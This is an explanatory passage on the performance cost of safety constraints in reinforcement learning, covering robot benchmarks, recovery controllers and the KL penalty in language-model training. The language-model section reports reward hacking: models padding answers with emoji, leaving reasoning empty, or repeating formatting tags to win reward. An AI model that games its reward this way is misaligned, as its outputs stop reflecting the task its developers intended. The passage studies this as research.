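A few games raise the Atari means a lot, above all Asterix, where the fixed-interval version scored almost eight times as much as PPO. The medians are a better guide and show a small gain. The version that waits was significantly better than PPO in six of the 16 games and significantly worse in none, though with only five training runs per game and a lenient test. On Brax, this version changed its target in about 97% of rounds, so it hardly differed from PPO. The fixed-interval version changed its target less often there and scored 7% lower than PPO on average.

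These results show that an agent can change its target policy in large steps without losing performance, which removes one reason for conservative updates. They don't make improvement any easier to guarantee. Sandhu and Parr prove that an SV-PPO update is an improvement if the value estimates are accurate enough and the behaviour policy has almost stopped changing, but the agent cannot measure the quantities in the theorem and uses the stability of its estimates as a proxy. The theorem's conditions are also as strict as those of the older theorems. With $\gamma = 0.99$, if the behaviour policy changes by 1% in the last round, the penalty in the bound is 200, twice the largest possible advantage. The behaviour policy in these experiments takes steps about as large as PPO's.

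## Experiments with simulated and physical robots

Worst-case bounds for learning under a strict safety limit range from no extra data to ten thousand times as much, which is too wide to be much use for a particular robot. An engineer can measure the difference by training the same robot with and without the safety rule and comparing the two runs. This can take minutes in a fast simulator, but on a real robot it requires deliberately running the version that is more likely to break something.

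### Reading a cost ratio from learning curves

A learning curve plots a robot's total reward per episode (its *return*) against training steps. To get a cost ratio from two curves, we choose a return, find the step at which each curve first reaches it, and divide one step number by the other. The table gives these steps for an invented wheeled robot and two invented safety methods.

| Return | Unconstrained | Method A | Method B |
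|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 million steps | 3 million | 2 million |
| 20 | 4 million steps | 6 million | never |
| 25 | 6 million steps | 9 million | never |

Method A has a cost ratio of 1.5 at every level, so it learns more slowly, but longer training makes up the whole difference. Method B has a ratio of 1 at a return of 10, but it levels off at 15 however long it trains, so its ratio at 20 is undefined. If every run stops after 4 million steps, A will have reached about 13 and B 15. Experimenters could not tell from these results that only A would keep improving, and would probably recommend B.

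The count of safety violations has to cover all training up to the target return. Suppose that the unconstrained robot breaks a rule on 8% of its steps and method A on 4%. By the time each reaches a return of 20, the unconstrained robot has broken rules 320,000 times and method A 240,000 times. Method A halves the rate of violations but prevents only a quarter of them, because it takes more steps to reach that return.

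Both runs should also use the same software. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained one safe algorithm in two simulators, on closely matched versions of a task in which a four-legged robot moves under a speed limit. The return levelled off near 3,000 in both, after about 1.0 million steps in one and 1.9 million in the other. Differences in the physics and the code produced this 1.9-fold difference in training steps, with no change in the safety rule.

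### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of simulated tasks for such comparisons. A robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile objects and moving obstacles. The suite has three robots. Point can only turn and drive forwards or backwards, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs and must first learn to walk.

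Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested five algorithms on 18 combinations of robot, task and difficulty. Two of them, PPO and TRPO, ignored safety. Their *Lagrangian* versions subtracted a penalty from the reward for every unsafe step and kept raising it while the robot exceeded the limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The fifth, constrained policy optimization (CPO), calculated a new penalty at each update. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps and the Doggo robot for 100 million, with three runs per task. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, with PPO's result set to 1.

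| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian versions removed almost all of the excess cost and lost about 70% to 75% of the return. CPO lost much less, with a return of 0.78, but its robots still had more than half of PPO's excess cost. Because CPO failed to meet the limit, its return is weak evidence of how much return a method loses by meeting it.

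Safety constraints reduced return more in crowded environments. TRPO-Lagrangian achieved 45% of TRPO's return on the easier tasks and 14% on the harder ones, which have many more hazards. The reduction also depended on the robot, with TRPO-Lagrangian achieving 39% of TRPO's return with Point and 8% with Doggo. PPO-Lagrangian achieved no return with Doggo, although plain PPO taught the same robot to walk and complete its tasks within the same 100 million steps. Ray and colleagues had seen constrained algorithms avoid hazards with simpler, legless robots and unconstrained algorithms control legged ones, but none of the constrained algorithms they tried could do both. A robot that stands still breaks few rules, so penalizing violations before it can walk may teach it not to move.

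These figures compare the algorithms after a fixed number of steps, the same approach as the experimenters who stopped at 4 million, so they are not cost ratios. A low score could reflect slow learning, a lower limit on performance, or both. Ray and colleagues also tuned the algorithms by hand and warned against treating the scores as the best each could do. Results in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the direct successor to Safety Gym, support that warning. CPO's ratio of average reward to average cost on the navigation and speed-limit tasks ranged from 0.17 to 0.56 depending on which of three software libraries implemented it.

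### What newer benchmarks changed

Many newer experiments leave out the unconstrained run. *SB-TRPO* (2025), for example, introduces an algorithm for hard limits and compares it on Safety-Gymnasium with ten others, all of them constrained. This comparison can show which safe method is best, but it can't measure the alignment tax. The paper also sets the limit at zero, which leaves no safety margin because no policy can do less than zero damage. The strict sample bound of Vaswani and colleagues has no finite value in that case.

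In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues compared unconstrained PPO with seven safe methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs of 500 million steps per setting. The whole simulation runs on a graphics processor at up to about a million steps per second, so one run can take as little as 13 minutes. The safety limit is again a cost of 25 per episode.

In one episode of the simplest navigation task, PPO drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. CRPO, a safe method that improves reward while the safety constraint is met and reduces violations when it isn't, steered around most of the hazards and reached 31 goals.

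The next table extends that comparison to all eight tasks, using the final scores that Tomilin and colleagues report. For each task, it shows the reward earned within the limit as a percentage of the highest reward that any of the eight algorithms earned, whether or not that algorithm stayed within the limit. The "best safe" columns use the algorithm that earned the most within the limit, and the others use PPO-Lagrangian, which Safety Gym also used.

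| Task | Easiest level, best safe | Easiest level, PPO-Lagrangian | Hardest level, best safe | Hardest level, PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 92% | 92% | 88% | 11% |
| Push a block among hazards | 100% | 41% | 82% | 12% |
| Circle inside a boundary | 90% | 71% | 45% | 42% |
| Reach with an arm | 86% | 49% | 61% | 9% |
| Walk between hazards | 100% | 98% | 39% | 19% |
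| Humanoid under a speed limit | 45% | 45% | 32% | 30% |
| Humanoid under a low ceiling | 100% | 53% | 47% | 34% |
| Six-legged robot keeping some feet off the ground | 99% | 92% | 1% | 0% |
| Median | 95% | 62% | 46% | 15% |

With a well-chosen algorithm, the limit reduces reward only slightly at the easiest level. On two of the tasks at that level it has no effect, because even PPO stays within it. At the hardest level, the median loss is more than half of the reward. These figures somewhat understate the loss a developer should expect, because they use the best safe method for each task, chosen after the results were known. A developer would have to try all seven methods to find it. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most reliably, in 96% of cases, but its median reward at the hardest level is a third of the best safe method's.

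The labels "safe" and "unsafe" also imply a sharper distinction than the results support. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost on the easiest circling task was 25.3, just over the limit. On the hardest goal task, FOCOPS, a safe method that restricts each change to the policy, had the highest reward and a cost of 26.6.

### Slow learning, low ceilings and bad tuning

No agent that obeys the rule could earn all of the missing reward. A humanoid rewarded for moving forwards, for example, will earn less under a speed limit. But several results in CRAX suggest that the algorithms cause a good part of the shortfall.

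The block-pushing task is the clearest case of a low reward that looked like a heavy tax but came from poor learning, not from the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian's reward was 26.6 after 500 million steps, against 64.5 for plain PPO. Tomilin and colleagues then reduced PPO's cap on changes to an action's probability, a setting unrelated to safety, from 0.3 to 0.1. PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose to 81.2 after only 300 million steps, with its cost still at 24.9.

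The same experiment weakens the comparison with PPO. Tomilin and colleagues tried different settings only for the safe methods, and unconstrained PPO might well have improved too. PPO's scores are also unstable. Its reward on the speed-limit task was 5,376 at the first level, 5,966 at the second and 2,583 at the third, although the levels differ mainly in the speed limit, which PPO ignores. On the hardest goal task, PPO earned 25.7, while another algorithm earned 52.7 and broke the limit almost as badly. A developer who ignored safety would have chosen that algorithm, so the table uses the best of all eight algorithms as its standard, though better tuning might raise that standard too.

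Tomilin and colleagues also found that some robots were more cautious than necessary. On the hardest version of the walk between hazards, agents trained under the safety limit from the start left much of their safety budget unused. Agents trained first without the limit and then with it used more of the budget and performed better. On the reaching task, the same approach left all but one of the methods over the limit.

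Tomilin and colleagues also measured how fast the methods learn, using the area under each reward curve, and how far the agent exceeded the safety limit on average during training. P3O, which raises its penalty whenever the agent breaks the limit, was the fastest of four methods on average at the easiest level. It also had the most violations on every task but one. On the speed-limit task, its average overshoot during training was larger than the entire safety budget, although the final policy was safe. A developer who trains in simulation can ignore those violations, but on a real robot they would be accidents. The comparison did not include PPO, so it doesn't show how fast these methods learn relative to unconstrained learning.

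The strictness of the limit affects reward as the theory of the safety margin suggests. When Tomilin and colleagues tightened the limit for PPO-Lagrangian from 25 to 15, reward fell much more than it rose when they loosened the limit to 35. Tighter limits also lowered rewards in *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents play a first-person video game from its screen images. PPO-Lagrangian kept close to the limits there too, and often had the lowest reward. But the method that did best in HASARD, a version of PPO-Lagrangian that adjusts the penalty more smoothly, came well behind P3O and FOCOPS in CRAX. The tax measured for a safe algorithm in one benchmark therefore may not hold in another.

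All of these numbers are uncertain because training involves chance, and two runs of the same algorithm can end with very different scores. Tomilin and colleagues found that with three runs per task, the number used in Safety Gym, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average score. Five runs reduced this to 22%. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from twenty because the first three happened to have similar scores. Safety Gym's averages over 18 tasks are steadier than its results for single tasks, but a cost ratio of 1.3 on one task would be undetectable with three runs.

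### Testing each update on a simulated road

Guaranteed-improvement methods rarely appear in these benchmarks. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applied one, high-confidence policy improvement, to simulated driving. Its planner trains each candidate policy as PPO does but adopts the candidate only if it passes the test on recorded drives.

The planner's return was 64% higher than PPO's in ordinary cruising, 45% higher when another car cut in and 108% higher when a car ahead braked hard. The planner also contains a hand-written driving policy and uses the learned one only where it expects the learned one to do better. PPO had no such fallback. The results therefore don't establish that caution had a negative alignment tax, because the comparison cannot separate the benefit of testing updates from the benefit of having a competent fallback, particularly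 early in training.

The test itself uses up data, because Hu and colleagues train the candidate on one part of the recorded drives and judge it on another. An unconstrained learner could train on all of them. Hu and colleagues compare only finished planners, so their results do not show how much sooner the planner would have learned with the extra data.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

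Falls are a more natural measure of safety for a walking robot than an abstract score. One way to prevent them is to give the robot a second controller that takes over when a fall is likely. In Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2021), a *safety critic* estimates the risk that the robot will soon break a constraint. When the estimate passes a threshold, a recovery policy steers the robot back to safety. The main policy can then be trained for the task alone.

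*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler trigger. The learning policy acts while the robot stays within a safe region around its normal standing posture, and a fixed recovery controller brings the robot back upright when it leaves that region. The region starts small and grows during training. Because it is deliberately small, the recovery controller takes over far more often than the robot would have fallen.

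These interventions can slow learning because PPO assumes that the policy it is improving chose every action in its data. If the recovery controller chose some of them, PPO credits or blames the learning policy for actions it did not take. The usual correction is to reweight the data by probability ratios, but these are undefined when the recovery controller always gives the same response to the same state, and can be very unstable otherwise. Daneshmand and colleagues measured up to 13 orders of magnitude more variance with the weights than with their own method. A version with capped weights lost 40% of the reward on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

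Daneshmand and colleagues' own correction leaves the recovery controller's actions out of the update. The rewards that follow an intervention still count, so the policy can learn that certain actions lead to trouble. They prove that this gives the correct direction of improvement for the robot and its recovery controller acting together.

In ten runs on each of three simulated robots, the method had 21 to 255 times fewer falls during training than PPO, and its final reward was at least as high. On Ant, all ten of its runs reached the target reward and no run of the five rival methods did, though nearly 9% of interventions still ended in a fall. Caution apparently did not reduce final reward, and faulty bookkeeping may have caused most of the learning penalty in earlier recovery methods.

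However, the comparison assumes the recovery controller already exists. If someone has to train it by trial and error, the falls during that training should also be counted, which reduces the advantage over PPO. The published figures are fair for a developer who already has such a controller or can train one in simulation, where falls do no damage. Daneshmand and colleagues also expect the controller to stay on after training, so the finished robot still depends on it. They don't claim that their method makes learning on hardware practical, since the simulated robots trained for far more steps than a physical robot could manage.

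A method can also use conservative estimates without being any safer. *COP-Q* (2026) tests several ways of combining two value estimates on simulated walking robots. On a two-legged walker, the version with conservative estimates fell 88 times in 1,000 test episodes, and the version that kept the two estimates independent fell 19 times. On a humanoid, the conservative version fell 970 times and the independent version 912. Both learned slowly, so a developer who used either would have accepted a delay for very little safety.

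### How caution can save time

Falls cost nothing in a simulator, which resets the robot instantly. On hardware, somebody has to pick the robot up, check it, perhaps replace a part, and put it back at the start. With $h$ hours of training, $f$ falls and $r$ hours lost per fall, the elapsed time is

$$T = h + f r.$$

Suppose an unconstrained robot needs 20 hours of training and falls 60 times, while a cautious one needs 26 hours and falls 6 times. If recovering from each fall takes another 10 minutes, the unconstrained robot takes 30 hours in total and the cautious one takes 27, so the cautious robot finishes 10% sooner despite needing 30% more training.

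| Time lost per fall | Unconstrained | Cautious | Cost ratio in elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (simulator) | 20 hours | 26 hours | 1.30 |
| 10 minutes | 30 hours | 27 hours | 0.90 |
| 1 hour | 80 hours | 32 hours | 0.40 |

The cautious robot spends 6 more hours training and avoids 54 falls, so the two robots take the same total time if each fall adds 6 minutes and 40 seconds. A small robot that lands on a foam mat may lose less time than that per fall, and a heavy one that cracks a joint will lose far more. The calculation leaves out the time needed to build the safety system. Spending five hours setting up a recovery controller on the machine would bring the cautious total to 32 hours and make the unconstrained robot faster again, at least for the first task. The controller might then work for later tasks without more setup time.

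Besides elapsed time, simulated experiments leave out damage to the robot and the work of supervising it. Each fall may use up spare parts, and a bad one can end the project. Someone usually has to watch the robot, so 30 hours of training may also mean 30 hours of wages. In human-in-the-loop methods, that person also acts as the recovery policy, stopping the robot or taking over the controls. This may reduce falls, but it requires constant attention, which a developer who counted only samples would not record.

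Automatic resets can reduce this labour. Daneshmand and colleagues describe a 2018 method in which Eysenbach and colleagues trained a second policy to return the robot to its starting position. The robot aborts an attempt when this policy predicts that it could not get back. Aborting attempts restricts exploration, as any safety rule does, but it also avoids some manual resets.

### Learning on physical robots

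The training runs in CRAX are too long to carry out on a real robot. A robot that makes 60 decisions per second would need 96 days of continuous operation to complete 500 million steps. Safe learning on hardware therefore relies on methods that learn more from each trial, usually by starting from prior knowledge and building a model of the robot.

*Safe Bayesian optimisation* does this for systems with only a few adjustable settings, such as the gains of a drone's flight controller.

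1. The engineer supplies one combination of settings that is known to be safe.
2. The algorithm tries it and fits a statistical model that predicts performance and safety for other combinations, with a margin of error for each.
3. It considers only combinations that would be safe even at the pessimistic end of that margin.
4. Among these, it tries one that may perform better or that would show whether neighbouring settings are safe too, and then updates the model.

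The safe set grows outwards from the starting point as the margins narrow. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) credits the approach with real-world successes but notes that it is limited to a few parameters. A neural network that controls a walking robot has thousands of parameters.

The SOOPER method starts from a cautious policy derived from old data or a simulator. While the robot runs, SOOPER adds the damage so far to a pessimistic estimate of the damage still to come if the robot took its next intended action and the cautious policy then finished the episode. If the sum is below the limit, the robot continues with the policy it is learning. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. Most of the trial and error happens inside a learned model of the robot, where each attempt ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over. From that point,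 the attempt earns only the reward expected from the cautious policy, so the learner can earn more by finding better behaviour that stays within the limit.

Wendl and colleagues report safe learning on real hardware as well as in simulation. In simulation, SOOPER did substantially better than other safe exploration methods in reward and safety. This is good evidence that a better method can reduce the performance lost to caution, but a comparison among safe methods does not show how much of that loss remains.

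*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of a physical experiment. A fast remote-controlled race car had to drive around a stack of tyres to a goal, with its controller making 60 decisions per second. Delays in the motion tracking and steering made this harder, so the controller also received the five most recent measurements. The researchers measured unsafe behaviour by the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions with the tyres.

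Their algorithm keeps a set of models of how the car might respond, all consistent with the data. Before each run, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that keeps the expected cost within the limit in every model. It also requires the run to provide enough information, so the car explores only when its best current plan would provide too little. The engineer can trade one kind of tax for another by changing the number of models. Using more models takes more computation, but one of them is likely to be closer to the truth, so the limit needs a smaller safety allowance and the car can be less careful.

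Over three repetitions, the car improved on its starting policy and kept the collision cost within the limit throughout. A variant that checked only the average prediction had higher collision costs during training. The experiment therefore shows that the car can learn safely and that checking several models makes learning safer. It did not measure the alignment tax, because both versions had a safety limit and the main experiment included no unconstrained run on the car.

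Training the car also took work that the learning curve leaves out. It began with recordings of real drives, which someone had to collect first. Vignola and colleagues also name manual resets as a practical limitation, because the method assumes that every attempt starts afresh. An unconstrained learner would need resets too, probably more of them, and might have needed repairs.

A direct measurement would use two identical cars with the same recorded drives and learning algorithm, with the safety limit switched off on one. The experimenters would log samples, collisions, repair time and hours of supervision until both cars reached the same performance. Three repetitions would probably be too few. If real cars vary as much as the simulated tasks in CRAX, the interval would extend 40% either side of the estimate, too wide to detect the 10% difference in the invented example. Running each version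 of that example ten times would take 570 hours and include 660 falls. Even with ten repetitions, the intervals on the hardest simulated tasks were about 30%.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that most applications of reinforcement learning were still simulations that ignored safety, and that few studies had examined how much data a safe policy requires. The extra data, compute and time that caution requires on physical robots are therefore largely unmeasured. Simulated figures are a poor substitute because they leave out repairs and resets, which a cautious robot needs less often.

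Developers can also avoid much of the alignment tax by letting a robot fall hundreds of thousands of times in parallel simulations, where it does no harm, and then transferring the finished policy to the physical machine. Daneshmand and colleagues note that it has become common to fine-tune walking robots in the real world afterwards. For a team that can do this, the alternative to cautious learning is unconstrained learning in a simulator, and any tax on hardware applies only to the fine-tuning. Where no simulator is accurate enough, as Ray and colleagues expected for complicated interactions between AI systems and people, all the learning would have to take place under the safety rule.

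## Keeping a language model close to its starting point

No simulator reproduces people's judgment of text, so developers who train language models on human preferences ask people to rate or compare answers, train a second network to predict the ratings, and let the language model learn from the predictions. This second network, the *reward model*, is reliable only for text similar to what people rated. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, a conservative rule that lowers the language model's reward the further it moves from the model they started with. When models began to learn from automatically checked answers instead, some developers decided they no longer needed the rule.

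### The penalty and the clip

A language model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response. Many recent systems use the GRPO (group relative policy optimization) algorithm. The model generates several responses to the same prompt, and training makes the tokens of responses with above-average reward more likely and those of the others less likely.

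With the penalty, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual way of spreading the penalty over the tokens. Each token costs about $\beta$ times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. A token that goes from 10% to 20% costs $0.69\beta$, and one that goes from 0.1% to 20% costs $5.3\beta$.

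The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which is about image generators, derives the effect when each output is either right (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0). The odds of a right output grow by a factor of exactly $e^{1/\beta}$, and an output the reference model could never produce remains impossible. The table applies this to a task the reference model gets right 1% of the time.

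| Weight $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Best possible pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.6% |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | practically 100% |

If right answers are rare, a penalty weight of 0.2 allows about the same improvement as drawing 148 answers and keeping a right one if there is one. Weights of 0.04 or less hardly limit what the model could achieve on such a task. They can still affect training, because the penalty influences every update and real training stops well short of the optimum. GRPO rescales rewards, so the weights in real systems correspond only roughly to those in the table.

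PPO uses clipping in place of updates with an improvement guarantee because clipping takes less compute. Clipping compares the model with the version that wrote the latest batch of responses, so it limits each step but not the total distance from the starting model. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that the usual 20% clip gives unlikely tokens much less room to rise than likely ones. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one round, while a token at 90% has a cap of 108%, so the clip doesn't limit its rise. If the clip held exactly, the unlikely token would need at least 22 rounds to reach 50%.

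The DAPO team raised the upper limit to 28%, which cuts that minimum to 16 rounds. Adding this change raised their score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, from 36 to 38. This small gain is a direct measurement of how much the more conservative rule had lowered the score. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) got its best validation results with an upper limit of 40%.

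The penalty's original purpose is to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training without it can collapse onto a few kinds of response that the reward model wrongly scores highly. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that fills its answers with bold words or emoji to get a higher reward.

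The penalty also reduces forgetting, the loss of older skills as training on a new task changes the network. This protection is indirect because the system computes the penalty only on training prompts. Clipping mainly guards against instability by keeping one noisy batch from changing the model too much.

### What the reference model costs

To calculate the penalty, the system has to run every finished response through the reference model. By a common rule of thumb, one forward pass through a network with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ operations per token. Writing a response takes one such pass per token, and training on it takes about $6N$ operations, because working backwards through the network costs twice as much as going forwards. The reference pass therefore adds

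$$\frac{2N}{2N+6N} = 25\%.$$

In most systems the share is lower because they do other computation too. Many run another pass to record the probabilities under the policy that generated the responses, which lowers the share to 20%. PPO usually also trains a second network to estimate values. DAPO's system discards some of the responses it generates, because a group whose answers are all right or all wrong provides no learning signal for GRPO.

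The reference pass should usually take an even smaller share of elapsed time. A model generates tokens one after another, which leaves much of a graphics processor (GPU) idle, while the reference pass can process all the tokens of a finished response at once. The DAPO team also notes that the few longest responses tend to determine how long generation takes. If generation takes 60 seconds per step and training takes 30, the reference pass should take about 10 seconds, because it needs a third of the arithmetic of training. That would lengthen the step by 11%.

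The reference model also takes up memory, typically two bytes per parameter. Training with a standard optimizer needs around 16 bytes per parameter, so the reference model adds about an eighth to that, not counting the memory for intermediate results.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured both costs in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. They trained two models to refuse harmful requests, using GRPO with the penalty, GRPO without it, and their own method, NSPO.

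| Method | Llama3-8B, time per step | Llama3-8B, peak memory | Qwen2.5-7B, time per step | Qwen2.5-7B, peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without penalty | 81.2 s | 68.7 GB | 94.3 s | 69.0 GB |
| GRPO with penalty | 108.5 s | 70.5 GB | 128.9 s | 68.7 GB |
| NSPO | 84.8 s | 72.1 GB | 102.3 s | 72.1 GB |

The penalty made each step 34% longer on one model and 37% longer on the other, well above the supposed maximum of 25%. Short responses explain part of the increase. Niu and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens, so generation probably took up a smaller share of each step than it does in reasoning training. But that can only raise the figure towards 25%, not above it.

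The 25% limit applies to operations, not hours, and the rest of the extra time may come from copying the reference model between memories. An 8-billion-parameter reference model takes up 16 GB, or 4 GB on each of four GPUs, yet peak memory rose by less than 2 GB on one model and fell slightly on the other. The software may have kept the reference model in the computer's main memory and copied it to the GPUs at every step, which would take time without adding any arithmetic. This is a guess, because the table does not break down the time within a step.

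The time does not depend on $\beta$. A penalty with a weight of 0.0001 requires the same reference pass as one with a weight of 0.2, so weakening the penalty until it barely affects learning saves no computation.

### A cheaper rule for safety training

Niu and colleagues dropped the penalty because, in safety training, the reference model is less safe than the model being trained, so the penalty pulls the model back towards the behaviour that training is meant to remove. In their experiments, the model trained using GRPO without the penalty became much safer but lost a lot of general ability. With the penalty, it kept its general ability but was much less safe.

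The strength of the penalty in that comparison is unclear, because the main text gives a weight of 0.1 and the list of settings gives 0.001. At 0.001, the reference model would have almost no effect on which policy is best under the objective, so any harm to safety would have to come from slower learning. The discrepancy does not affect the timings.

NSPO protects general ability in another way. Before training, it runs 1,000 examples of general knowledge, mathematics and code through the model and records the inputs to each layer. Suppose that the columns of a matrix $K$ are those inputs, $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, and training proposes to change it by $\Delta$. NSPO removes the part of $\Delta$ that would affect the recorded inputs, so that

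$$(W+\Delta)K = WK.$$

The layer then produces the same outputs as before on those examples, but its outputs on other inputs can change. In practice the match is only approximate, because Niu and colleagues treat small effects as zero.

NSPO needs no reference pass during training. Its steps took 5% longer than those of unpenalized GRPO on Llama and 8% longer on Qwen, and it used about 5% more memory. The resulting models were safer than those trained with the penalty and kept most of their general ability. For this task, most of the penalty's extra computation was avoidable, since NSPO protected the model's older skills with much less. However, Niu and colleagues found that NSPO moved the parameters further from their starting point than GRPO did, with or without the penalty.

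### Reasoning models without the penalty

From early 2025, many developers trained models to reason at length about problems with checkable answers. A program compares the final answer with the correct one, so there is no reward model to exploit. The DAPO team dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting point, arguing that a model learning to reason in long chains has to move far from it anyway.

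*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that the penalty exists to keep the model where the reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based checker is accurate everywhere. It added that dropping the penalty saves memory and computation and might improve results. The paper's own training run took 27 hours on eight GPUs. By the 25% estimate, a reference pass would have added up to seven hours.

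Neither team measured what removing the penalty contributed. DAPO reached 50 points on AIME 2024, compared with 30 for plain GRPO, and overtook an earlier DeepSeek result of 47 with half the training steps. But the DAPO team attributed the gain to five other changes in its breakdown. Filtering out the uninformative groups added the most, at eight points. Liu and colleagues set the penalty's weight to zero throughout and cited another group's work to support the possible improvement. The two papers show that a model can learn to reason well without the penalty, but not how much faster it learns.

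The argument from accurate checkers is also incomplete, because a checker can be right about answers and still reward the wrong behaviour. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a model learned to leave its reasoning section empty and give only the answer. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model lengthened some responses by repeating the formatting tags. They also found that removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model easily caused training to collapse, and that a penalty weight of only 0.0001 prevented this. They thought this might be specific to their task.

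### A reference model that moves

NVIDIA's researchers kept the penalty in *Scaling Up RL*, also with a weight of 0.0001. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instructions for about 16,000 GPU-hours in total. They worried mainly about *entropy collapse*, in which the model settles early on a narrow set of responses. GRPO learns by comparing the 16 responses to each prompt, so it learns little when they are nearly the same.

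The experiment compared four versions of the training. Plain GRPO without the penalty collapsed early. The small penalty, the wider clip from DAPO and an adaptive bonus for variety each reduced the problem, and the final system combined the penalty with the wider clip. The results are curves of variety during training, which support the claim about stability but don't give a ratio of steps or hours.

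As the model improved, it moved away from its fixed reference model, and the penalty for doing so could come to dominate the training signal and shrink the updates. NVIDIA therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimizer. When the researchers extended their first run without a reset, its score on programming problems fell sharply. After a reset, the scores recovered and continued to rise. Because the reference and the optimizer were reset together, the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

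After a reset, the penalty also applies only to how far the model has moved since that reset, rather than to its whole distance from the starting point. A series of modest moves can therefore take the model arbitrarily far from where it began. The penalty still steadies training, much as clipping does on a shorter timescale, but it no longer keeps the model near behaviour that anyone has checked.

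### What developers do in 2026

Practice remains mixed. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty in its training objective but reports that the best strength varies by subject. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none at all could improve performance, though the paper gives no figures for the improvement.

DeepSeek also found a fault in the usual way of estimating the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 50% and the current model gives it 0.1%. If the current model produces that token, the standard formula returns a value of about 493, compared with 0.2 for a token whose probability has doubled. Occasional values this large make training noisy and can degrade the model's output. DeepSeek corrected the formula to remove the bias. Some of the harm that other developers attributed to the penalty may therefore have come from how they estimated it.

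The reference pass adds only modestly to the computation in a whole project. DeepSeek used more than 10% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, the much larger first stage in which a model learns from text. The reference pass takes at most a fifth of the operations in penalized training ($2N$ out of $10N$), so if penalized training uses 10% as much compute as pretraining, the reference pass uses at most 2% as much.

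In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and applied the penalty only in the first stage, when the model was learning to reason from scratch. They then trained the original model to imitate the shortest correct solutions from that stage. They continued without the penalty because they thought it would restrict exploration unnecessarily now that the starting point was strong.

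NVIDIA's researchers had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same consideration. They thought dropping the penalty made sense for untrained base models, but kept it because their own model could already reason. DAPO dropped the penalty for a base model and *Ring-Zero* kept it for one, so the quality of the starting point does not seem to determine whether researchers keep the penalty.

Smaller projects also differ in how they use the penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason with tools, sets the penalty's weight to zero and relies on clipping. *CoReMem* (2026), which trains coding agents that carry notes from one task to the next, uses a weight of 0.2 to keep them close to the base model. *ReMem* (2026) trains recommendation agents that summarize what they have read and then give an answer. It penalizes only the summaries, because the reward scores the answers directly.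 This follows the penalty's original purpose most closely, since it applies the penalty only where the reward is a poor guide.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that without a penalty, GRPO's errors increased during training when the reward was rare and came only at the end. A penalty prevented this collapse by keeping each model close to the version that had written the latest batch, which needs no extra copy of the network. The models started from scratch and had no reference model, so at least in that experiment, stability did not require staying near the starting point.

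### Fewer samples for a different goal

The penalty might also reduce the amount of data needed. Zhao and colleagues studied a simplified problem in which each response is a single action and people rate the responses. An ordinary learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ ratings to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. Zhao and colleagues proved that with the KL penalty in the objective, the number falls to the order of

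$$\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}$$

when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Both formulas leave out a factor for how complicated the reward could be.

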